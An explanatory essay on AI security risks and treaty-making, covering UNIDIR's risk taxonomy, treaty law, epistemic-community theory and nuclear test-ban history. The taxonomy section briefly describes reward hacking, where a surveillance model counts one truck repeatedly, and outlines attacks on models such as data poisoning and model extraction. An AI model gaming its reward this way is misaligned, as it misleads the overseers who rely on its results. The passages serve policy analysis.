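# Shared understanding of AI security risks as groundwork for international treaties

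## What counts as an AI-specific security risk, and how states make binding agreements

Governments discuss the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to international peace at the United Nations, in regional organisations, at summits and in private meetings of experts. The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Some states want a treaty, a written agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it, while others prefer political promises. Much of this diplomacy is based on the idea that states must agree on what the risks are, what causes them and what to call them before they can bind themselves to address them.

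In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2023) wrote that managing the risks of AI first requires "technical understanding, and a shared lexicon". Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument from history in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote that shared scientific understanding had been a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, although it did not guarantee cooperation.

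Puscas was laying the groundwork for confidence-building measures and left the question of treaties open. These measures are steps, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of terms, that lower mistrust without limiting weapons. Pouget and colleagues were concerned more with scientific findings than with vocabulary, and "progress" covers more than treaties. Neither work claims that states must share definitions before they can bind themselves by treaty, so that claim needs separate evidence.

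Shared understanding here means agreement among experts or states on what a risk is, what causes it and what to call it. It does not imply agreement on what to do. For example, in papers submitted in 2023 to UN talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), the State of Palestine and Russia both warned of technical malfunction and hacking. Yet Puscas observes that states that acknowledge such risks hold different views on the instruments for dealing with them.

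Even this modest kind of agreement is hard to reach for AI. Pouget and colleagues point out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states. Private companies hold much of the best data and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Scientific opinion also shifts as the systems change, so a definition that experts agree on this year may not fit next year's systems well.

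### UNIDIR's taxonomy of risks

Many technical communities had studied AI risks in their own fields by 2023, but Puscas found no framework that connected them. Existing taxonomies classified the risks differently. RAND, a US research organisation, had divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic ones. Two British centres had sorted AI risks by the stage at which they occur, from design to long-term use. Definitions of "risk" also varied. The International Organization for Standardization defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Puscas focused more narrowly on how AI might make armed conflict more likely or otherwise damage international security. This covers accidents and escalation, weapons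 whose use states struggle to contain, and worsening relations between states.

The resulting taxonomy has two clusters: risks of the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction) and risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation).

Safety risks are unintended failures that follow from the way machine learning works. To build a program that recognises ships, engineers give it thousands of pictures of ships, and it extracts patterns that separate ships from other things instead of following written rules. Such a model can be brittle, meaning that it performs well within the conditions of its training data but breaks outside them, sometimes after only a change in the weather. Another safety problem is specification, the difficulty of turning what a designer wants into a goal that a machine can pursue. Puscas imagines a surveillance system that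 earns a reward for each military truck it detects. It may learn to circle over one truck and count it repeatedly, earning rewards without doing what the designer wanted. Engineers call this reward hacking. They catch many such failures in training, but cannot count on catching them all.

Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks, and Puscas sorts them with the scheme that security specialists use for ordinary computers:

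- Confidentiality attacks extract hidden information. An attacker who queries a model often enough can build a close copy of it, or find out whether a particular record was in its training data.
- Integrity attacks make the model give wrong answers. The attacker may "poison" the training data, or make small changes to what the model sees once it is in use. In one experiment, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle.
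- Availability attacks slow the system down or stop it, for instance with inputs that force a neural network to consume far more energy than usual.

Attacking an AI system is often easier than defending it. In one study of altered inputs, the researchers wrote several versions of their attack in an afternoon, each in fewer than 20 lines of code.

Risks of human–machine interaction can arise even when the machine works as designed. People can trust a system too little and ignore its good advice, or trust it too much and follow its wrong recommendations or overlook errors it fails to flag. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Its operators had too little training, confusing displays and ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Puscas attributes the deaths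 to these causes and not to a failure of the system. But safety failures and human ones are not always easy to separate, and Puscas also mentions that trainers had already seen that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

In the second cluster, miscalculation means acting on a misreading of an adversary or a situation on the ground. Intelligence services use AI to sift satellite images and public sources, and armed forces have shown interest in programs that forecast enemy moves. A flawed summary can therefore reach people who decide on the use of force. Rival states may also misjudge how advanced the other's AI is and arm themselves accordingly.

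Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict. A state may escalate on purpose, to send a signal or gain an advantage. It may also escalate by accident, through a misstep or the misuse of a weapon, or inadvertently, when it deliberately does something it considers minor but its adversary considers grave. Autonomous weapons could speed up fighting so much that commanders have no time to de-escalate. The danger is greater still when nuclear forces are involved, because states may use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, and faked video or audio could mislead leaders in a crisis.

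Finally, proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. Researchers showed in 2022 that drug-discovery software could design new molecules, many of them toxic. Language models may help people write malicious code. AI programs themselves also spread, since anyone who has one can copy and adapt it at little cost. Adding simple autonomy to a cheap drone is not very difficult.

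One scenario in the UNIDIR report involves several of these categories. An air-defence system guarding a military base can respond eight seconds after it detects a threat. Its algorithm classifies an unusual glare on the horizon as a missile attack, an example of brittleness, because the model's training did not prepare it for this condition. There is also a problem of human–machine interaction, since an operator could hardly check the alarm in eight seconds. The system launches interceptors, and another state's early-warning systems register an incoming threat. Officials there take the mistaken launch for an attack (miscalculation) and order a counter-attack (escalation). A hacker could set off the same sequence by poisoning the training data, in which case it would begin with a cybersecurity problem.

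States could interrupt this chain at several points, some of which require more agreement than others. A hotline between the two capitals would help whether the cause was glare or a hacker. But a common rule for testing target-recognition models would require states to agree on what brittleness is and how to measure it. The claim that definitions must come first is therefore more plausible for some instruments than for others.

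The scenario is hypothetical, and Puscas concedes that the worst cases remain partly speculative. Accidental wars have been rare. When tensions were very high, human leaders usually looked for a way to avoid war, and the fear is that an automated system would respond without doing so.

### Which risks are specific to AI

An AI-specific security risk is a danger to international peace and security that arises from how AI systems work or fail, or from what they newly make possible. Brittleness, reward hacking and several of the attacks on models clearly qualify. According to Puscas, some AI security risks are new because they stem from the nature of the models rather than from defects in a particular product. A software company can often patch faulty code, but the developer of a vulnerable model may have to retrain it, and a defence against one attack can leave the model open to others.

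Other risks in the taxonomy are old ones that AI makes worse. Researchers have discussed the hazards of automation since the 1970s. Miscalculation is not new either, as Puscas says, but AI can increase its scope and scale. Cold War theorists developed the concept of escalation for nuclear weapons; AI adds speed and takes the human decision-maker at least partly out of the process. Proliferation is partly old and partly new. Governments have tried for decades to stop the spread of chemical weapons, and AI increases the number of people who might attempt to make them. A newer problem is that AI programs themselves can be copied at almost no cost, which strains export controls.

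When AI enlarges an existing risk, states often already have terms for it, and sometimes law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chemical weapons regardless of what software helped design them. A lack of common terms should be a greater obstacle for a danger like brittleness, for which diplomats had no existing vocabulary.

The term "loss of control" has been used in different senses. The UN's scientific panel on AI uses it for cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The 2023 taxonomy has no separate heading for it, though parts of the idea appear under specification and escalation. Russia's paper of the same year used the phrase for a weapon that suffers a technical failure or that hackers reprogram. The panel's definition does not specify a cause, so it would also cover a system that had neither been hacked nor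 broken down. Two delegations could therefore endorse the same sentence about loss of control with different dangers in mind. This kind of confusion is probably the best argument for a lexicon, and UNIDIR pursued the matter with a workshop and a survey of states in 2024.

### From talks to a treaty in force

The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests for whether a document is binding: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the document, and it must be in writing. Binding documents can be called "treaty", "convention", "agreement" or "protocol", but the title alone does not determine whether a document is binding.

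Treaty-making usually starts with a mandate, which is a decision to open talks on a particular subject. A body such as the UN General Assembly can issue one, as can the members of an existing treaty. A mandate to discuss a problem is weaker than a mandate to negotiate a treaty on it. In negotiations, delegates bargain over the text, and their rules of procedure strongly affect the result. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any one state formally objects, so delegates can adopt only what the most reluctant state will accept.

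Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. States at a treaty conference can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty. Signing expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

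A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. Between signature and ratification, governments have time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, and only on the states that have consented. Treaties with many parties commonly enter into force after a set number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by states in a particular category, which can let a few governments hold up everyone else. Entry into force can take many years. States concluded a convention on treaties with international organisations in 1986, and it had still not entered into force when the UN Treaty Collection published its guide in 1999.

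Negotiators have ways to make agreement easier. A state may attach a reservation, declining to apply certain provisions, if the treaty does not forbid this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. States can also start with a framework convention, which is a general treaty, and later add a protocol, a further treaty under it with specific duties. They did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. This sequence matters for the claim about definitions because it lets states bind themselves in general terms while they are still working out the details of a problem.

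A voluntary norm is a standard that states endorse politically without legal obligation. The United States issued one for military AI in February 2023, a political declaration under which states should keep humans in control of decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to be bound, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Even so, parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 reflected customary law or later became binding as custom. States can agree on voluntary norms more quickly because these need no ratification, but a state that ignores one does not violate a treaty.

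Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, is a separate problem from defining its terms. Two states may agree on exactly what an autonomous weapon is and still have no way to tell from outside whether a given drone is one.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments Track 2. Track 2 participants can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, so they can agree more easily, but their agreements carry less weight. A group of governmental experts is a Track 1 UN body. States appoint its members to study a question and report on it, normally by consensus. Despite its name, such a group may contain more diplomats than scientists, and its definitions tend to reflect what governments will accept.

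### How expert agreement may reach governments

The best-known theory of how expert agreement becomes agreement between states comes from the political scientist Peter M. Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of recognised experts with a claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and Haas gave them four defining features:

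1. Members share values, which give them a reason to act together.
2. They share causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and therefore about which policies would reduce it.
3. They share tests of validity, the standards by which their field accepts or rejects a piece of knowledge.
4. They share a policy enterprise, a common set of practices directed at the problem, presumably because they believe that people will be better off as a result.

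The combination separates an epistemic community from a lobby or a profession. Haas argued that its members would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. Economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians might form an epistemic community. Machine-learning engineers are also a profession, but a group of them would come much closer to Haas's definition if they agreed on how a brittle model could start a war, what would count as evidence for it, and what governments should do.

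The mechanism begins when leaders face a technical problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and their success depends on what other states choose. They may not notice how little they understand until a crisis or a scientific discovery disrupts their routines. They then turn to specialists, who explain the problem's causes and likely effects, show how it connects with other issues, and propose policies. The theory's boldest claim is that specialists may also change what a government takes its own interest to be. Finally, the specialists' influence becomes institutional as they take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their ideas pass from one government to others, and cooperation can outlast the crisis that began it.

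If Haas is right, treaties should be more likely when leaders are unsure of their interests and when experts agree and have access to power. Governments that listened to the experts should act before those that did not, and the treaty text should reflect the experts' ideas. Haas's study of the ozone layer became the theory's main evidence. He also held that states "must reach some consensus" on the nature and scope of a problem before they can agree on how to deal with it together. This is close to the claim about definitions, though "some consensus" is a weaker requirement than a finished lexicon.

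Haas did not think knowledge was enough. He noted that governments have responded differently to the same expert evidence, and that earlier studies had not explained how reluctant states come to accept findings that contradict their view of their interests. When experts disagree, political considerations tend to determine the outcome. Expert agreement can even make a treaty less likely. In talks on international commodity agreements, new knowledge led to the conclusion that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

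The main rival explanation starts from interests and power. An article in E-International Relations notes that realism and neoliberalism, long the dominant theories of international relations, both treat states' interests as fixed. On this view, governments take advice that serves their existing goals and disregard the rest, and a treaty follows when powerful states expect to gain from it. Haas acknowledged that leaders might call in experts to justify a decision they had already made, or to have someone to blame if it went wrong, but he wrote that the experts could still end up steering policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

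David Toke objected that Haas credits experts with too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, agreed that the theory has trouble accounting for other groups, but rejected Toke's further charge that Haas treats experts or their knowledge as superior. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most research looked at groups of scientists in single cases.

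Studying only successes is a serious weakness. If experts agree, governments consult them and a treaty follows, Haas's explanation fits, but so does the view that the governments wanted the treaty anyway. The order of events is more informative. If a powerful state opposed a treaty and changed its position after hearing the experts, while its economic and military circumstances stayed much the same, that is evidence for Haas. If it changed its position only when a ban required it to give up little, that is evidence for the rival view. Cases in which experts agreed and no treaty followed are just as useful, as are treaties that states concluded while the experts still disagreed.

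## Expert agreement on nuclear control and test detection, 1946 to 1996

The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of Haas's theory because it includes expert agreement that led to no treaty, as well as a treaty that states signed despite some disagreement among experts. Between 1946 and 1996, scientists from rival states worked together on whether the world could control atomic energy, whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests, and finally how to build a network to police one.

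### The 1946 committee and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Its twelve members were the states on the Security Council and Canada. By late July they had two incompatible proposals, one American and one Soviet, and they decided to clarify the scientific facts before arguing further. They asked a committee of scientists, one from each member state, whether effective control was possible.

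The scientists met almost every day in August. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), they used only published information, some from before the war and some released by governments after Hiroshima. They considered how someone might divert uranium at each stage from the mine to the bomb. Mines looked fairly easy to watch, because a few pounds of nuclear fuel required many tons of ore. Refineries were harder to watch, because processing always loses some material and a thief could pass off a theft as an ordinary loss. The critical stage was the production of concentrated fuel, which a small and easily hidden plant could turn into weapons. A country that wanted only electricity would still go through most of the steps that led to a bomb.

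On 26 September the committee unanimously adopted its report, which found nothing in the available science to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. The report did not conclude that control would work, and the Soviet member cautioned that the information was incomplete and most of the conclusions were therefore hypothetical. The scientists did not recommend a system of control, and they left political feasibility to others.

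In the autumn another committee of the commission went through the same stages and defined five kinds of safeguard: accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing. "Inspection", for example, meant independent scrutiny of operations, while "management" meant direct power over a plant's daily decisions. Within a year of its creation, the commission therefore had a unanimous account of the technical danger and a set of terms for discussing how to control it.

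Its members still disagreed about who would give up what, and when. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, had presented his government's plan in June. It drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal that proposed an international authority for atomic energy. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments that no state could veto. Under his plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was in place. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, recounts that the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before meaningful negotiations, and that neither side moved in the six months after Baruch's speech.

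The veto was another obstacle, because it was the Soviet Union's main protection in a United Nations where it was usually outnumbered. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* gives Soviet unwillingness to surrender the veto as a reason the plan failed. Baruch was also an inflexible negotiator. When the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, asked for time to think, Baruch gave him three days, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. At the end of December, ten members voted for a report that included the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

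A more tactful American would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Soviet archives do show a scientist having some influence. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved the addition of inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. Skobeltsyn's letter may have caused this change in the Soviet negotiating position, but it did not affect the bomb programme.

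Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of international control "overdetermined". The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up hope of international control. They studied the episode for lessons about AI, but caution that nuclear technology is in some ways easier to control, because states can control its supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry.

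### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Radioactive fallout brought scientists back to the negotiations. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the mid-1950s both superpowers accepted that they should at least discuss a test ban. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and described technical studies as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

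The two sides read this sentence differently, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Soviet officials thought a treaty was coming and the experts would handle the formalities, while American officials thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. So the United States sent physicists, with three fairly junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

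The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* described it as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

The experts had little trouble working out how to detect tests in the air or the sea. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound from an underwater explosion travels a long way through the ocean. A deep underground test releases no debris, so the experts had to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. They knew of one way to tell the two apart, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement should be up at every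 distant station, while an earthquake should cause a first movement down at some stations.

This method works only if the first movement stands out from the background noise, which depends on the number of stations and their distance from the event. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. Both sides accepted a system based on his proposal. The published report recommended 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* of that August.

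Penney expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the remaining tenth, between 20 and 100 events a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* calculated that two to eight times a month, one side would have grounds to suspect the other of cheating. Each inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles.

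The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. This was much the same dispute as in 1946. The agreement on detection also rested on little evidence. When the experts met, only one nuclear explosion had been fully contained underground, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

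### How new data undid the agreement

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the results were discouraging. The earlier estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude had been too high, so an explosion of a given yield resembled a smaller earthquake than the experts had thought, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. The first ground movement was also harder to read than they had assumed. The Geneva network would now meet its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

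Soviet negotiators refused to consider the data, arguing that the instruments differed from those the conference had specified. Time magazine reported that for months they would not listen to the new evidence. But some of their later criticism was sound. Only two of the eight explosions had produced usable records, and fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also included stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and this lowered the average magnitude.

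Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, proposed a way to cheat. If a state set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being permanently crushed, and much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought it would probably make a bomb look about ten times smaller. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the idea in Geneva, the Soviet scientists conceded that it was valid in theory but said that nobody had shown it to work in practice.

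A 5-kiloton test, the size at which the 1958 network was supposed to work, shows what was at stake. Seismologists relate a test's magnitude, *m*, to its yield in kilotons, *Y*, by measuring explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales give a relation published in 1981 for tests in wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock, in Nevada:

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 3.92 + (0.81 × 0.70), or about 4.5. If decoupling makes the bomb look ten times smaller, *Y* becomes 0.5 and the magnitude falls to about 3.7. Latter's factor of 300 applies to the signal itself. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in the size of the wave, so dividing the signal by 300 lowers the magnitude by log 300, or about 2.5, to 2.0. American experts thought the Geneva network could reliably detect tests down to a magnitude of about 4 to 4.5, and the muffled test would be well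 below that by either estimate.

The result also depends on the rock. The table repeats the calculation with a relation that American experts used in 1960 and a later one for the main Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan.

| Relation | 5 kt, fully packed in rock | 5 kt, apparent yield cut tenfold | 5 kt, signal cut 300-fold | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, used in 1960: 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | about 19 kt |
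| Nevada, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | about 10 kt |
| East Kazakhstan, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | about 2.5 kt |

These differences mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb. The test ban came to depend on that number. The experts of 1958 had estimated 20 to 100 such earthquakes a year at about 5 kilotons. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that there were probably 700 to 3,000, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Each could be a reason for an inspection. At Romney's estimate, a complete ban would require the Soviet Union to accept far more inspections than it was willing to, or the United States to trust the Soviet Union more than it did.

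The United States responded in February 1960 by proposing to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and to allow roughly twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and no inspection quota. Neither government knew that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons at the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing. The limit would therefore have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones.

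Romney's estimate turned out to be badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists had concluded that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes they could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion was close to zero. They had found a better test than the first movement. When an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963.

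The original agreement was therefore more accurate than the revision that destroyed it, but nobody could have known that in 1959. In 1961, a 3-kiloton American explosion in New Mexico salt produced a stronger signal than a 5-kiloton one in Nevada, which was encouraging for detection. But the same data put the New Mexico explosion at a depth of about 130 kilometres, when its true depth was 350 metres, so the inspection rules that the Soviet Union favoured would have classed it as an earthquake.

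### The 1963 treaty

The formal negotiations that began in October 1958 faced problems besides seismology. In February 1959 the delegates were deadlocked over who would staff the control posts. *Deadlock at Geneva*, a press report from that month, described Soviet negotiators as doubting the integrity of international staff and asking how they could be sure the staff would not cover up for the West. In August 1961 the Soviet Union ended a moratorium that had lasted almost three years and began its largest series of tests so far. The talks broke up in January 1962.

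New research gradually lowered the disputed number. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. They also cut their demand from about twenty inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. Neither leader closed the small gap that remained. Soviet officials regarded inspections as a cover for espionage, and US Senate approval of a complete ban was doubtful even if Khrushchev accepted the American figure.

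Leaving underground tests out of the treaty broke the deadlock. In August 1962 Britain and the United States had offered a partial ban as an alternative to a complete one, and the Soviet Union had rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The treaty entered into force in October.

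This outcome partly supports the claim that shared understanding comes first. States banned tests in environments where experts agreed that tests could be detected, and left out underground tests, where experts disagreed. Space fits this pattern less well, because the treaty banned tests there even though a US panel had judged them hard to detect in 1962. The treaty also included no control posts or inspections, so each side relied on what it could observe from outside the other's territory.

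The treaty also required little of either military. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, which is roughly what one would expect if the parties' interests explain the treaty.

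### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

The third round began in 1976 with no treaty in sight. On a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments appointed its members, but its terms of reference allowed it only to describe what a network would detect, not to judge whether that was good enough for a treaty, the question that had caused so much trouble after 1958. Richards and Zavales see value in that distinction because whether a capability is acceptable is ultimately a political question, and governments had repeatedly asked scientists to answer it.

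The group first designed a network on paper, with about 50 stations and shared data centres. It then ran three trials. For two months in late 1984, stations in more than thirty countries measured the arrival times and strength of seismic waves and exchanged the figures. In 1991 they sent complete recordings to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Complete recordings gave analysts far more data, but exchanging them had required a political decision, since the Soviet Union did not agree to it until 1986, under Gorbachev. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single data centre near Washington. Primary stations sent data continuously, and a larger set of auxiliary stations sent data on request.

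By then diplomats were ready to negotiate a complete ban. The Cold War was over, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and in January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was now called, began talks. It finished a text in about two and a half years. The treaty's seismic network follows the design of the third trial, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The total of 170 happens to match the network negotiators had discussed in 1960, but Richards and Zavales report that the 50 primary stations alone should detect weaker events than anyone then expected from all 170. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles.

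The treaty also settled the old argument about inspections. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, so a suspicious event does not trigger one automatically and no state can veto one.

Despite the scientific groundwork, India blocked the treaty text in August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus. India objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the assembly adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

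They could not bypass India's second objection. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it, and in late 2026 it was still not in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. More than 170 other states have ratified.

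When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued among other things that the network could miss very small or muffled tests, so Latter's theory still had political influence forty years later. The network has operated for years under a preparatory organisation in Vienna, and it recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

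### How much credit Pugwash deserves

The Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from East and West, began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and presents them as a forerunner of today's meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists.

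Two political scientists have made the argument in more detail. In a 1992 article in the journal issue that Haas introduced, Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists formed an epistemic community around the idea of arms control. Their ideas reached the Kennedy administration and then, partly through Pugwash, their Soviet counterparts. Adler's main evidence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, not the test ban. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) deals with testing directly and argues that contacts with Western scientists helped to change Soviet policy under both Khrushchev and Gorbachev. Evangelista also found that such influence depended on access to top leaders. The centralised Soviet system gave scientists few ways to reach those leaders, but a leader who listened could act on their advice quickly.

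The clearest sign of Pugwash's influence on the 1963 treaty is the "black box". In September 1962, at a conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs that could record inside a country without foreign staff. The Soviet government had been insisting that monitoring from outside its borders was sufficient, but within months it took up the idea, suggested three sites and agreed that international personnel could help install the boxes.

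The timing does not show why it changed, because the Cuban missile crisis came in October, between the scientists' proposal and the official one. Richards and Zavales attribute the new flexibility on both sides to the crisis. Both explanations could be true, since the crisis may have made the leaders want a deal and Pugwash may have given them something to propose. But the black boxes were meant for a complete ban, which failed, and the 1963 treaty did not need them. The case that Pugwash shaped the treaty's text is therefore weak. Pugwash may have done more to build trust between the two sides, though that is much harder to trace.

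The evidence for Gorbachev's period is somewhat better. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists from a private environmental organisation install seismometers near its main test site, which it had refused to let governments do for decades. The arrangement grew out of personal contacts between scientists and showed that monitoring inside the country was feasible. It also suited Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet testing and wanted Washington to follow. Scientists had found no such opening in July 1963. The American delegation in Moscow included one seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange for him to meet his Soviet colleagues, but heard that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

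## Scientific assessment and the treaties on ozone and climate

The talks on the ozone layer mainly divided allies, the United States and the European Community, whereas in the nuclear talks scientists advised governments that regarded each other as enemies. The ozone talks produced what is probably the most successful environmental treaty so far, and they are the main case behind Haas's theory. Climate change is a useful comparison because its science is older but its treaties are weaker. Its main scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is also the model people most often propose for AI. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN aim for something like it, and the UN's scientific panel on AI borrows from it.

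### A treaty before the evidence, 1974 to 1985

Ozone is a form of oxygen. Most of it lies high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys such stable chemicals, they drift slowly upwards until strong radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which can go on destroying ozone for decades.

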